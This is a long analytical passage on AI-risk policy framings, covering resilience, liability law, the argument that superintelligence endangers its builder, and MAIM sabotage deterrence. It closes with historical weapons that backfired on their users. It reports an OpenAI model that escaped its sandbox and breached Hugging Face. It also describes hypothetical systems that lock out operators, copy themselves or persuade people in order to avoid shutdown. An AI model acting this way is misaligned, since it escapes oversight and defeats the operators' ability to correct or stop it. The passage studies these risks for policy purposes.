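Narayanan and Kapoor place the main defence against misalignment outside the model. They want governments and companies to improve resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it, by strengthening cybersecurity and protecting critical infrastructure. These measures also work against human attackers, so they are worth having even if misaligned AI never becomes a serious danger.

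They reject the alternative, nonproliferation, which means limiting who can build or obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on models that anyone can download. They argue that the necessary knowledge is already widespread and that falling costs will make such limits harder to enforce. They also argue that if the limits fail suddenly, people will have little experience of defending themselves. In the 2026 essay they add that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restriction delays access by a few months at most.

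The attack on Hugging Face gives them some support. The company said its own AI had been integral to detecting and investigating the breach, according to Scientific American. But safety guardrails intended to stop attackers kept it from using leading American models for the work. AEI's *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (2026) explains that investigators have to feed a model material from a real attack, which triggered the guardrails. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used Chinese models instead.

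The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the case for resilience further, arguing that society should expect and "even welcome" such incidents. It compares the attack to the Morris worm, a student's 1988 experiment that infected 10% of the machines on the internet and prompted industry and government to prepare for malicious attacks. Small accidents can teach useful lessons, but nobody can ensure that the first serious accident will be small or recoverable.

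Cotra suggested that Narayanan was assuming both that defenders would keep up and that there would be a clear warning if they did not, and he agreed. He added that if no warning came, it would most likely be because people had not measured the right things. Cotra doubted that defenders could always use some AI systems to restrain others, because misaligned systems might cooperate with each other.

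The defences are also far from complete. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that many systems, including schools, hospitals and power grids, are at real risk, and that the US government has done little to improve resilience. Their case is therefore partly a proposal to build defences that do not yet exist.

"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that releasing open models and dividing authority among many regulators, which would help if AI is normal, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. It recommends pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course. It also supports incident reporting, transparency requirements and whistleblower protection, which would help in either future. These are probably its most useful proposals for misalignment inside a laboratory, since defensive measures such as hardening a power grid do not reveal what a developer's unreleased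 model is doing.

### Whether the risk is speculative

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that conflict partly because they define a speculative risk as a danger whose true probability might be zero, where further research could settle whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and more measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nuclear war is different because no observation could establish in advance that it will never happen. They also think estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too subjective to guide policy, since there are no comparable past events to calculate them from. In their view, governments should not restrict people's freedom based on premises that reasonable people reject.

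The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters disagree about nuclear war as well. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. It also points out that in early March 2020, some people dismissed the possibility of a Covid pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions about how the virus would spread abroad. Covid is a convenient example in hindsight, but the AI Futures Project is right that uncertainty about whether a danger exists is not a reason to act as if it doesn't. Astronomers took the asteroid YR4 seriously enough to keep measuring it, and Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want governments to fund more research on AI risks.

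That research has not settled the matter. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to loss of control, including strategic deception and self-preservation. They rated the evidence overall as "weakly plausible", which describes its quality and direction, not a probability. The evidence for strategic deception was the broadest, although much of it came from artificial experiments. Studies of whether AI systems can replicate themselves had conflicting results, and the evidence leaned against models having situational awareness, meaning knowledge of themselves and their circumstances. The review covered only systems available up to mid-2025.

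This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the question is open, but gives less support to their hope that research will settle it. Astronomers could track the asteroid YR4 without making an impact more likely, but a realistic test of whether a model can escape and spread would risk letting it do so. Uuk and colleagues warn that responsible researchers may therefore be unable to test the most dangerous properties under realistic conditions.

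### Markets and product law

In policy debates, the general-purpose framing often becomes the simpler claim that markets and existing law will deal with unsafe AI. *Radical Optionality*, an online essay on AI policy, describes the view that competition itself will reward safety, and grants that this view has some merit. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business, though they want regulation to fill the gaps. Their best example is self-driving cars, where Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the industry, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They admit that social media turned out differently, because it was hard to trace harm to a particular product and regulators were slow to act.

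Market pressure could correct some kinds of misalignment but not others. A firm will stop paying for an AI bookkeeper if it catches the system inventing entries, but not if the system hides them well. A model in internal testing has no customers who could leave. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that a sufficiently powerful company might do catastrophic damage before the market put it out of business.

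Courts might address some cases that markets miss. Legal scholars argue in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that negligence law can push AI companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says a court could infer fault from a self-driving car running a red light, without examining the car's software. But products liability mostly covers products that reach other people, and Ramakrishnan lists internal deployment among the limits on its scope in an article for the Yale Journal on Regulation.

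The Economist's *Should AI labs like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta be treated like the owners of dangerous animals?* (2026) reported that people had limited ability to sue over that summer's incidents. It described a proposal by Gabe Weil of the Institute for Law and AI to make developers strictly liable, as keepers of wild animals are, so that they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. Developers would then have a reason to contain a model while it was still in the laboratory, long before selling it. Strict liability would work best for losses that a developer could afford to pay, since no court could make a company compensate people for a permanent loss of control.

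Existing AI laws had gaps too. AEI found that the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois and New York would not have required reporting of the Hugging Face breach, and KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* (2026) reached the same conclusion about California.

### General-purpose AI rules that name loss of control

People can classify AI as a general-purpose technology without treating catastrophic misalignment as a remote risk. In law, "general-purpose AI" usually means a model that can competently perform many different tasks. The definition doesn't cover how quickly the model will spread or whether people will be able to correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this term for the systems it covers and devotes a chapter to loss of control. Uuk and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose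 AI names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess and mitigate.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys rules in places that are home to no frontier developer, including the European Union. It lists "behavior that resists correction or shutdown" among the risks that general-purpose models carry and narrower systems do not. The paper treats the models' generality as a reason for concern because a model acquires its capabilities in training, every product built on it inherits them, and no single use reveals them all.

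Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to regulate particular uses of AI, because a developer cannot foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose model. This is sensible for many risks. A hospital, for example, knows more than a developer about how its doctors will use a diagnostic tool. But only the developer can contain a model that it has not yet released.

Most of the rules that Schwab and colleagues surveyed follow the approach Narayanan and Kapoor favour. Only 22% of the provisions were legally binding, and binding duties mostly fell on those who deploy or buy AI. Prohibitions covered uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so they can usually be enforced only after harm occurs. None of the surveyed jurisdictions outside the European Union legally required developers to evaluate their models.

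## The case that AGI endangers whoever builds it

The danger-to-builder framing gives a state reason to fear its own AI programme. In the weapon framing it should fear its rival's, and in the general-purpose framing it need not fear any programme very much. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue for the danger to the builder by starting from the beliefs that would lead a government to race and working out what else follows from them. They do not try to show that superintelligence is coming or that it will be hard to control. Their argument is awkward for supporters of a race, who already accept its premises.

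### The assumptions behind a race

One of these beliefs is that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to the first state that builds it. Katzke and Futerman argue that this would require military capability to improve extremely fast. If it improved gradually, other states would keep up with their own projects or see the threat early enough to interfere. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a state that can still destroy its enemy's cities has not lost decisively.

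The other belief is that states are rational, put their own survival first, and understand what superintelligence could do. A government that didn't understand this would have no motive to race.

Katzke and Futerman write about superintelligence rather than AGI because it is the clearest case. AGI might strengthen a state by spreading through its economy, as Ding and Dafoe describe for electricity. Rivals could then probably stay roughly level. Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore covers only a race for a breakthrough that the racers expect to be decisive.

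### War before the project is finished

If an American superintelligence could disarm China, a rational Chinese government would see the American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was complete, with cyber, conventional or even small nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid the risk of a Chinese attack. China might not realise what was at stake, but then the United States would have no Chinese rival to race against. The United States might hide the project, but its electricity use, construction, supply chains and recruitment would probably give it away. Or China might hold back because it thought it could win, which implies a race so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety. That would rule out Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of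 a lead to work on alignment. Better security doesn't help much either, because China keeps pace if it can steal the research and has more reason to attack if it can't.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, accept most of this reasoning but are less sure that war would follow. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and neither country seems likely to attack a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

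### Loss of control

A state that avoided war would still have to control the AGI it had built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely the state would be to lose control. But they argue that anyone who believes AGI would give a decisive advantage must accept that losing control would be worse and more likely than if it gave no such advantage.

A system able to overwhelm the armed forces of every great power could also overwhelm those of the state that built it. Nuclear weapons need people to operate them, but a superintelligent system would be valuable to an army largely because it could act by itself. If it stopped doing what its builder intended, it could use all of its power for something else. The danger of losing control therefore grows with the military advantage that supporters of a race promise.

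The claim that failure would be more likely requires a longer argument. To be decisive, the system would have to outclass enemy armies and every other advanced AI system, including those of a rival a few months behind. Only extremely rapid improvement is likely to open such a gap, perhaps because AI systems automate AI research and each generation builds a better one. Katzke and Futerman also consider whether the leader could pull away gradually, but they expect that rivals would notice and respond, or that the technology would spread to them.

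Rapid improvement would leave little time to fix failures, as Aschenbrenner also warns, and a method that restrains one system may fail on a far more capable one. The race increases the danger by drawing money and researchers away from controlling AI and towards making it more capable.

The underlying faults are misspecified and misgeneralised goals. In *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, a shorter version of their case, Katzke and Futerman (2025) add that small discrepancies between a system's goals and its builder's could become large as the system grows more capable. Even a harmless-looking goal can lead a system to seek power and resources, because they help with almost any goal. Suppose an army tells a system to keep its command network running at all times. An operator who tries to switch the system off would obstruct that goal,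 so the system might lock the operator out even if it had no hostility towards people. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligent system could avoid shutdown without force, by spreading copies of itself across the internet or persuading someone to leave it running. They compare people who expect to restrain such a system to small children trying to control an adult.

The argument about severity is stronger than the argument about likelihood, which depends on how hard alignment is, a question Katzke and Futerman leave open. They do show that a government cannot easily defend two popular claims together: that superintelligence will arrive suddenly enough to win a war, and that engineers will have plenty of time to correct its faults.

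### Damage to liberal democracy

If the system does obey, the few people who direct it, whether in a company or a government agency, would have the same advantage over their own country's institutions as over foreign armies, which would make a coup far easier. Katzke and Futerman ask how Congress could oversee an agency with that much power, or how courts could enforce a ruling against it. People usually want the United States to win in order to protect liberal democracy from authoritarian rule, and a victory that ended American democracy would defeat that purpose.

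They suggest that the system might have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. A hurried, secret project would leave little time to work out what those principles should be. Operators also do not fully control a system built to refuse some of their orders, so a design that protects the constitution from them could make a mistaken system harder to correct.

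A state would not suffer both concentrated power and loss of control from the same system at the same time, because the first requires a system that obeys and the second requires one that does not. Katzke and Futerman instead describe war, loss of control and concentrated power as successive barriers, all of which a state must clear to win anything worth having. If, for illustration, a state had an 80% chance of clearing each barrier, it would have about a 51% chance of clearing all three.

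### How likely, and what to do about it

Others are much more confident that the builder would lose control. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it. Rendall and colleagues cite the book for the concern that a system which behaved well in training may behave very differently in new circumstances, as the coin-collecting agent did.

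MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) cites Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for an international moratorium on frontier AI, whose members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Katzke and Futerman also want an agreement not to build superintelligence, but they doubt it would need such enforcement. They think a government that understood the dangers would not want to build superintelligence as long as it believed others were holding back.

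Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has called the competition a "suicide race". In an October 2026 interview, described in InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей із ролі головних* (2026), he said people should think of superintelligence as a new species, not as a tool. It could copy itself, and robots more capable than people could clear land, build factories and make more robots. He imagined robots that wanted to cover California with data centres and treated residents who defended their homes as obstacles. The comparison helps explain why a builder would not simply own such a system. But no one guided the evolution of animals' drives, whereas developers have some, though imperfect, influence over what an AI system pursues.

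Tegmark describes a real risk, not a certainty. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely. Such a ban could end if researchers solved the safety problem.

Rendall and colleagues are even less certain. They think it is unsettled whether a superintelligent system's goals would conflict with people's, but that the possible loss is too great to ignore. They doubt that limits on capability would last, because better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They put more hope in joint research on safety, which would make it more likely that whoever builds superintelligence first knows how to align it.

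### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also fear loss of control, but *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a form of deterrence that does not rely on states trusting each other. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence must expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals would have a reason to do so because a state that kept control of the system could dominate all the others, and a state that lost control would endanger every country. Even the builder's allies might therefore want the project stopped.

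MAIM is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. A nuclear state deters an attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper, argues that this kind of retaliation is impossible in an AGI race because the loser would be too weak and, if the winner's system were misaligned, both sides would be ruined. Sabotage therefore has to come before the project succeeds. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja compare such sabotage to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

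Each state would watch for rivals crossing a red line, a step that would justify sabotage. Hendrycks suggests setting it at the point where thousands of AI systems are doing AI research with no people involved. If a rival crossed the line, a state would start with covert sabotage. If the rival continued, the state could move on to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. The rival could back down at any stage. To keep a conflict limited, states could build data centres far from cities. They could also accept inspections to show that their projects were harmless. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that this arrangement would prevent the most dangerous projects for some years, until states could agree on something more stable.

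Critics doubt that a state would recognize in time that a rival was near the red line. MIRI points out that fully automated research might lead to superintelligence too quickly for anyone to respond. A developer could also approach the line in small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack. Even developers often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign intelligence agency would know less. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the plan underestimates how hard it is to observe a rival's progress.

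Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence. They also argue that a red line need not be exact. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested that threshold. Inspections could make the line clearer over time. But MIRI points out that this is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, yet they need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

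Sabotage might also achieve too little. A developer whose training run is corrupted can go back to a saved copy. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the simulated crises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this only slowed the projects and stopped neither. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND add that a state that gives up its project is about as badly off as one that loses it to sabotage, so the threat gives it little reason to give up. Rivals might have to threaten targets unrelated to AI to deter a determined state, which would carry a much greater risk of war.

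Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A state that fears sabotage must spend money on defences, and may avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. This is a reasonable argument that MAIM could slow a race, but a weaker answer to loss of control. A few months' delay reduces that danger only if somebody uses the time to make the system safer, and a state under attack might neglect safety to catch up.

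States also have to believe the threat. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that every major state would have to take superintelligence seriously and know that the others did too. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly judged that nobody would go far enough to stop it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney similarly doubt that governments would have the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when much less is at stake. That makes some sabotage likely, but it deters a state only if the state expects it.

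### Objections to the framing

Some people accept that misalignment is dangerous but expect developers to solve it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes a race but sets out their argument carefully. Researchers may need very capable systems to learn how to align them, because results from weaker systems often fail to carry over. Capable systems could also do some of the alignment research, as in Aschenbrenner's plan. In that case, slowing AI down would slow alignment too, and a pause would gain much less than its supporters hope.

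This is a serious problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, whose case depends on alignment remaining out of reach. It weakens Katzke and Futerman's argument less, because alignment could be solvable and still take longer than a race allows. Studying capable systems also doesn't require a race. A developer could build one and spend two years examining it, but only if the developer wasn't worried about a rival overtaking it in the meantime.

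Others think the danger is too speculative. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or whether one is possible. He dismisses the idea that AI systems will work it out by improving themselves, calling it an old trope of Silicon Valley futurists. But Rendall and colleagues think coding agents' work for AI developers may already show the early stages of such self-improvement. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

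Newport's objection hardly matters to Katzke and Futerman's argument, because if superintelligence is impossible, a state loses the main reason to race for it as well as the main reason to fear it. The objection is stronger against people who want to restrict AI now, since restrictions have drawbacks even if superintelligence never arrives.

A rival may not believe in the danger either. Katzke and Futerman assume that states are well informed about what superintelligence would mean, but a government could easily believe in the military advantage and not in the loss of control, because technology has won wars before and no machine has yet escaped a superpower's control. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) treat a state's choice as depending on how bad it thinks a loss of control would be, regardless of how bad it would actually be.

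Americans may also be wrong about China. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence. They say that people in the United States, many of them in the technology industry, have done most to promote the idea, and warn that China could start racing because Americans keep insisting that it already is.

A state might fully understand the danger and still build AGI. Katzke and Futerman give an example that counts against their own conclusion. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks that doing so carries a 10% chance of losing control and endangering humanity. If it holds back, it expects a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, ending in either a loss of control or Chinese domination. If American leaders consider domination as bad as extinction, they will build it.

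The example depends heavily on that last judgement. If the Chinese system were certain to obey, American leaders who thought extinction more than twice as bad as domination would hold back. The example also treats China's 20% as fixed, although it depends partly on what the United States does. An agreement that cut it below 10% would reverse the decision even for leaders who thought the two outcomes equally bad. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that racing may make sense against a rival who is certain to race, but that a state can influence whether its rival races.

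Some leaders might still prefer the gamble. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They warn that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind. Better evidence about AI would not necessarily change such a leader's mind, because the disagreement is about whether losing control is worse than falling behind.

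Readers who discussed *The Manhattan Trap* online were most sceptical about its remedy, an agreement not to race. Katzke and Futerman expect such an agreement to be easy to monitor, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres and would look different from ordinary commercial AI. They add that monitoring need not be perfect if both sides badly want to avoid a race. Readers replied that commercial AI could develop into superintelligence gradually, with each useful product helping to build the next, so inspectors would have no clear line to look for. They also argued that a government could hide a data centre inside a steelworks that already used a lot of power, or race deniably by giving private companies contracts, electricity and help with infrastructure.

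Katzke and Futerman admit that monitoring would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. The point about gradual development is more damaging, because it applies even if inspectors could see every data centre. MIRI raised the same problem for MAIM and suggested moving the limit back to advanced chips and large concentrations of computing power, which inspectors can count. That would be easier to enforce, but it would restrict much AI that is not dangerous.

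Other readers questioned whether states are single, rational actors. Commercial pressure at home might outweigh a government's interest in restraint, and a race that was bad for citizens might still suit their rulers. One reader suspected that some American officials would welcome the chance to weaken liberal democracy. Another thought policymakers might want superintelligence mainly to make their country richer, in which case losing control of it might not threaten the country's existence. This objection falls outside Katzke and Futerman's argument, which concerns only systems powerful enough to defeat a superpower, but it may describe how many governments think.

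### What the framing leaves out

Warning builders about the danger to themselves gives them no reason to avoid harming others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list the misuse of an aligned AGI as a catastrophic risk in its own right, because a group controlling one might use it to seize world power. Katzke and Futerman recognise this danger inside the builder's own country. But a ruler who wants to be a dictator would not see the end of democracy as a loss. Solving alignment could make such a ruler more dangerous by removing the main reason to hesitate.

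Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also list gradual, passive loss of control, which they expect competition to drive. No builder would face an AI rebellion, and each might benefit from the process for a long time.

The framing also largely leaves out the harm of delaying AGI. An aligned AGI might cure diseases, slow ageing and greatly increase economic growth, and people who die during a delay would never benefit. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute's warning that a one-sided moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". The usual answer is that a delay postpones the benefits, while extinction would rule them out permanently. This answer is strong if the risk is large and the delay short, but weaker if patients must wait decades for a cure because of a small risk.

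Katzke and Futerman believe that states could keep most of AI's benefits by restricting only superintelligence. Medical research and consumer products could continue, and might even gain resources that a race would have taken from them. This depends on inspectors being able to distinguish a superintelligence project from the rest of the AI industry. If their critics are right that ordinary AI develops gradually into superintelligence, states would have to either stop early and lose many of the benefits, or risk stopping too late.

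## Weapons that harmed the side that used them

The argument that AGI endangers its builder is mostly theoretical, because nobody has lost control of an AGI. But armies have been injuring themselves with their own weapons for more than two thousand years, and the historical record shows what they did afterwards. Gas drifts on the wind, germs multiply in living bodies, malicious code copies itself between computers, and elephants and hired soldiers have aims of their own. Because these weapons harm their users in different ways, a precaution that works against one may be useless against another.

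### Gas at Loos

Germany made the first large chlorine attack of the First World War at Ypres, in Belgium, on 22 April 1915. Jones (2015), in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*, writes that the German troops advanced cautiously because they might walk into their own gas. They still gained two and a half miles by nightfall, the largest advance since trench warfare began. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* calls the attack a clear violation of the Hague agreements on the laws of war, and notes that the other main belligerents later used chemical weapons too. Britain condemned the German attack but made its own gas attack five months later, at Loos in northern France.

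British commanders hoped that chlorine, which is heavier than air, would sink into the dugouts and cellars that their artillery could not reach, forcing the defenders into the open just as the infantry arrived. According to *The Battle of Loos, 1915*, the plan called for 5,100 cylinders holding 140 tons of gas, enough to outlast the simple German masks.

On the morning of 25 September the wind was weak and unsteady. The engineers in charge of the cylinders warned against releasing the gas, but their commanders overruled them. In some places the gas blew back into the British trenches, and in others it hung in no-man's-land and hid the soldiers' landmarks. Further south, perhaps because the ground sloped towards Loos, it moved more or less as planned, and the infantry took the German front trench within minutes.

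The National Army Museum's *Battle of Loos* puts British casualties from their own gas at around 2,600 and says very few died. *The Battle of Loos, 1915* gives 2,632 casualties and seven deaths, and attributes them to the wind. Cylinder failures also contributed. In a report preserved in The National Archives' *Gas attack*, an officer with the 12th Highland Light Infantry wrote that two or three cylinders had burst and several more had leaked. He blamed his men's injuries on carelessness because he thought their gas helmets worked well. The British army suffered more than 50,000 casualties at Loos, so its own gas accounted for roughly 5% of them and hardly any of the deaths.

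The British carried on using gas, and armies found better ways to deliver it. Arming All Sides' *Poison Gas with references* (2014), published by a campaign group, says that the French fired phosgene, a more toxic gas, at Verdun in 1916, and that using shells made it less likely to blow back on them. Cylinder attacks continued too. In April 1916, near Hulluch, a mile north of Loos, German gas attacks killed 338 British soldiers, but some of the gas drifted back, and according to incomplete records the Germans had about 1,500 gas casualties of their own.

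### Germs at Zhejiang and Sverdlovsk

In May 1942 the Japanese army invaded the Chinese provinces of Zhejiang and Jiangxi to destroy airfields that American bombers might use against Japan. When it withdrew in August, its biological warfare organisation, Unit 731, contaminated wells and food and released fleas infected with plague. Unit 731 meant to infect the Chinese soldiers and civilians who would return after the Japanese had gone, but Japanese troops entered some of the contaminated areas and fell ill.

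Histories usually report more than 10,000 Japanese casualties and 1,700 deaths. Both figures come from one Japanese prisoner, whom American forces captured in 1944. He had seen statistics at a headquarters in Nanjing that listed more than 1,700 dead, mostly from cholera, and he believed the true number was higher because officers routinely lowered unpleasant figures.

Japanese army records match only part of the prisoner's account. The 13th Army recorded 11,812 men falling ill during the campaign, which is close to his estimate of casualties. But it recorded only 1,284 deaths from fighting and illness combined, and the 11th Army recorded 336 men killed. The total of 1,620 is lower than the number he reported for disease alone. The armies may have undercounted, or his figure may have included men who died later. Cholera and dysentery also spread naturally among soldiers on campaign, so nobody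 can say how many of the sick Unit 731 had infected. Japan probably sickened thousands of its own soldiers, but the number who died is much less certain than most histories suggest.

Japan's germ attacks backfired, but Chinese losses were far greater than Japan's. The Federation of American Scientists' *Japan* estimates that the attacks killed tens of thousands of Chinese people, and perhaps as many as 200,000, over the whole war.

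Japan kept pursuing biological weapons after Zhejiang. In December 1944, naval planners, with help from Unit 731's founder, Shiro Ishii, proposed flying seaplanes from submarines to spread plague on the west coast of the United States. General Yoshijiro Umezu, the army's chief of staff, stopped the plan in March 1945. According to a later account, he objected that it would turn a war against America into an endless war between humanity and bacteria. If that account is accurate, he feared losing control of the disease, though nothing links his decision to the illness in Zhejiang.

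The Soviet Union harmed its own citizens without using its weapon. In 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk was producing anthrax, which *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* says was intended for missiles. The plant relied on filters to keep the spores inside, but according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, nobody replaced it, and the machines ran as usual for several hours. Spores drifted over a nearby ceramics factory and into the town.

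The number of victims is still uncertain, partly because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Soviet reports listed 96 cases and 66 deaths, while witnesses spoke of about 105 deaths. *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting*, which used the outbreak to test a system for detecting bioterrorism, gives 77 confirmed cases of inhaled anthrax and 68 deaths over 43 days. It also says the plant may have released as little as a few milligrams of spores.

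Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not acknowledge the military cause until 1992. Meanwhile the programme continued, with a large new anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

Anthrax very rarely passes from one person to another, so the Sverdlovsk release behaved more like a cloud of gas than an epidemic. Smallpox is contagious, and in 1971 a Soviet field test on an island in the Aral Sea apparently started an outbreak that infected ten people and killed three. Health officials isolated patients and vaccinated tens of thousands of residents of the port of Aralsk, and they were able to contain the outbreak because an effective vaccine already existed. The outbreak did not become widely known until 2002.

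### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, malicious code later named NotPetya began wiping computers in Ukraine. The attackers had hidden it in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian firms used to file taxes. The code displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not recover the victims' files, so investigators concluded that the attackers wanted to do damage rather than make money.

NotPetya spread between computers on the same network using stolen passwords and EternalBlue. EternalBlue was a method of breaking into Windows that the US National Security Agency had probably developed and that hackers had leaked two months earlier. Unlike WannaCry, a worm that had spread in May, NotPetya did not search the whole internet for victims. The attackers may have hoped that this would keep most of the damage inside Ukraine. But a multinational company with an office in Kyiv often has one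 internal network for all its offices, and the code soon reached firms in Germany, Britain, the United States and Russia. Rosneft, a Russian state-controlled oil company, said it had to switch to a backup system.

The American and British governments blamed the Russian military for the attack in February 2018, which Russia denied. A former White House official estimated the worldwide damage at roughly $10 billion. Nobody has published a total for Russia, but its share was probably small. The security company ESET found on the second day that about 80% of infections were in Ukraine. It is also unclear whether the attackers regretted the spread abroad, since some analysts suspect they wanted to frighten foreign companies away from doing business in Ukraine.

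The NSA's role is arguably a better example of a weapon harming its maker. If it did develop EternalBlue, it expected to use a secret flaw against foreign targets. Instead, other people used the flaw against American companies. The drug maker Merck and the delivery company FedEx each lost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The attackers were not deterred. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks, including one on the 2018 Winter Olympics, less than eight months after NotPetya. The attackers may have become more careful about self-spreading code. Soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Microsoft reported that the destructive attacks it had seen were precisely targeted and that none had spread as indiscriminately as NotPetya.

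### War elephants

Ancient commanders used elephants to frighten horses and break up infantry lines. This often worked against soldiers who had never faced one. King Pyrrhus of Epirus, in northwestern Greece, routed a Roman army at Heraclea in 280 BC with the help of twenty elephants. But a wounded or frightened elephant would trample whoever was nearest, including soldiers on its own side.

Opponents learned to frighten war elephants into turning on their own side. When the Macedonian king Antigonus II besieged the Greek city of Megara in about 266 BC, the defenders supposedly covered pigs in pitch, set them alight and drove them towards his elephants, which bolted and trampled many of his soldiers. Antigonus then ordered his drivers to keep pigs with the elephants so that they would get used to them. This story comes from writers who lived about four centuries later. At Zama, in North Africa,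 in 202 BC, Roman trumpets panicked some of the Carthaginian general Hannibal's 80 or more elephants, which ran back into his own cavalry. No reliable count survives of how many men the elephants killed on their own side in these battles.

The Roman historian Livy describes a more drastic precaution. He writes that at the battle of the Metaurus in Italy in 207 BC, the Carthaginian general Hasdrubal's elephant drivers each carried a mallet and a chisel. If an elephant ran wild among its own troops, the driver hammered the chisel into its neck just behind the head. Livy says the drivers killed more of the elephants that day than the enemy did. Polybius, a Greek historian who wrote more than a century before Livy, does not mention chisels. In his account, six of Hasdrubal's ten elephants died along with their drivers, and the Romans captured the other four, whose drivers had abandoned them.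 Drivers may well have carried chisels, but the evidence that the method worked is thin.

Armies were slow to give up elephants. The Romans used them occasionally, though by the first century AD mainly to intimidate opponents. Rulers in South and Southeast Asia kept taking them into battle for many more centuries.

### Mercenaries

Unlike elephants, mercenaries can plan against their employer. Carthage relied heavily on mercenaries in its first war with Rome, and when it lost in 241 BC, it owed about 20,000 of them back pay. Polybius, whose history is the main source, writes that Gisco, the Carthaginian commander in Sicily, sent them to Africa in small groups so that the government could pay and disperse each group before the next one arrived. The government was short of money, so it let them gather in one place instead, hoping to persuade them to accept less.

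The mercenaries mutinied, and according to Polybius, 70,000 of Carthage's African subjects joined them. The rebels besieged Carthage and killed Gisco and about 700 other prisoners. Carthage needed more than three years to defeat them, and Rome took advantage of its weakness to seize Sardinia. There is no reliable count of the dead, and Polybius's numbers may be too high, but the revolt clearly threatened the state's survival.

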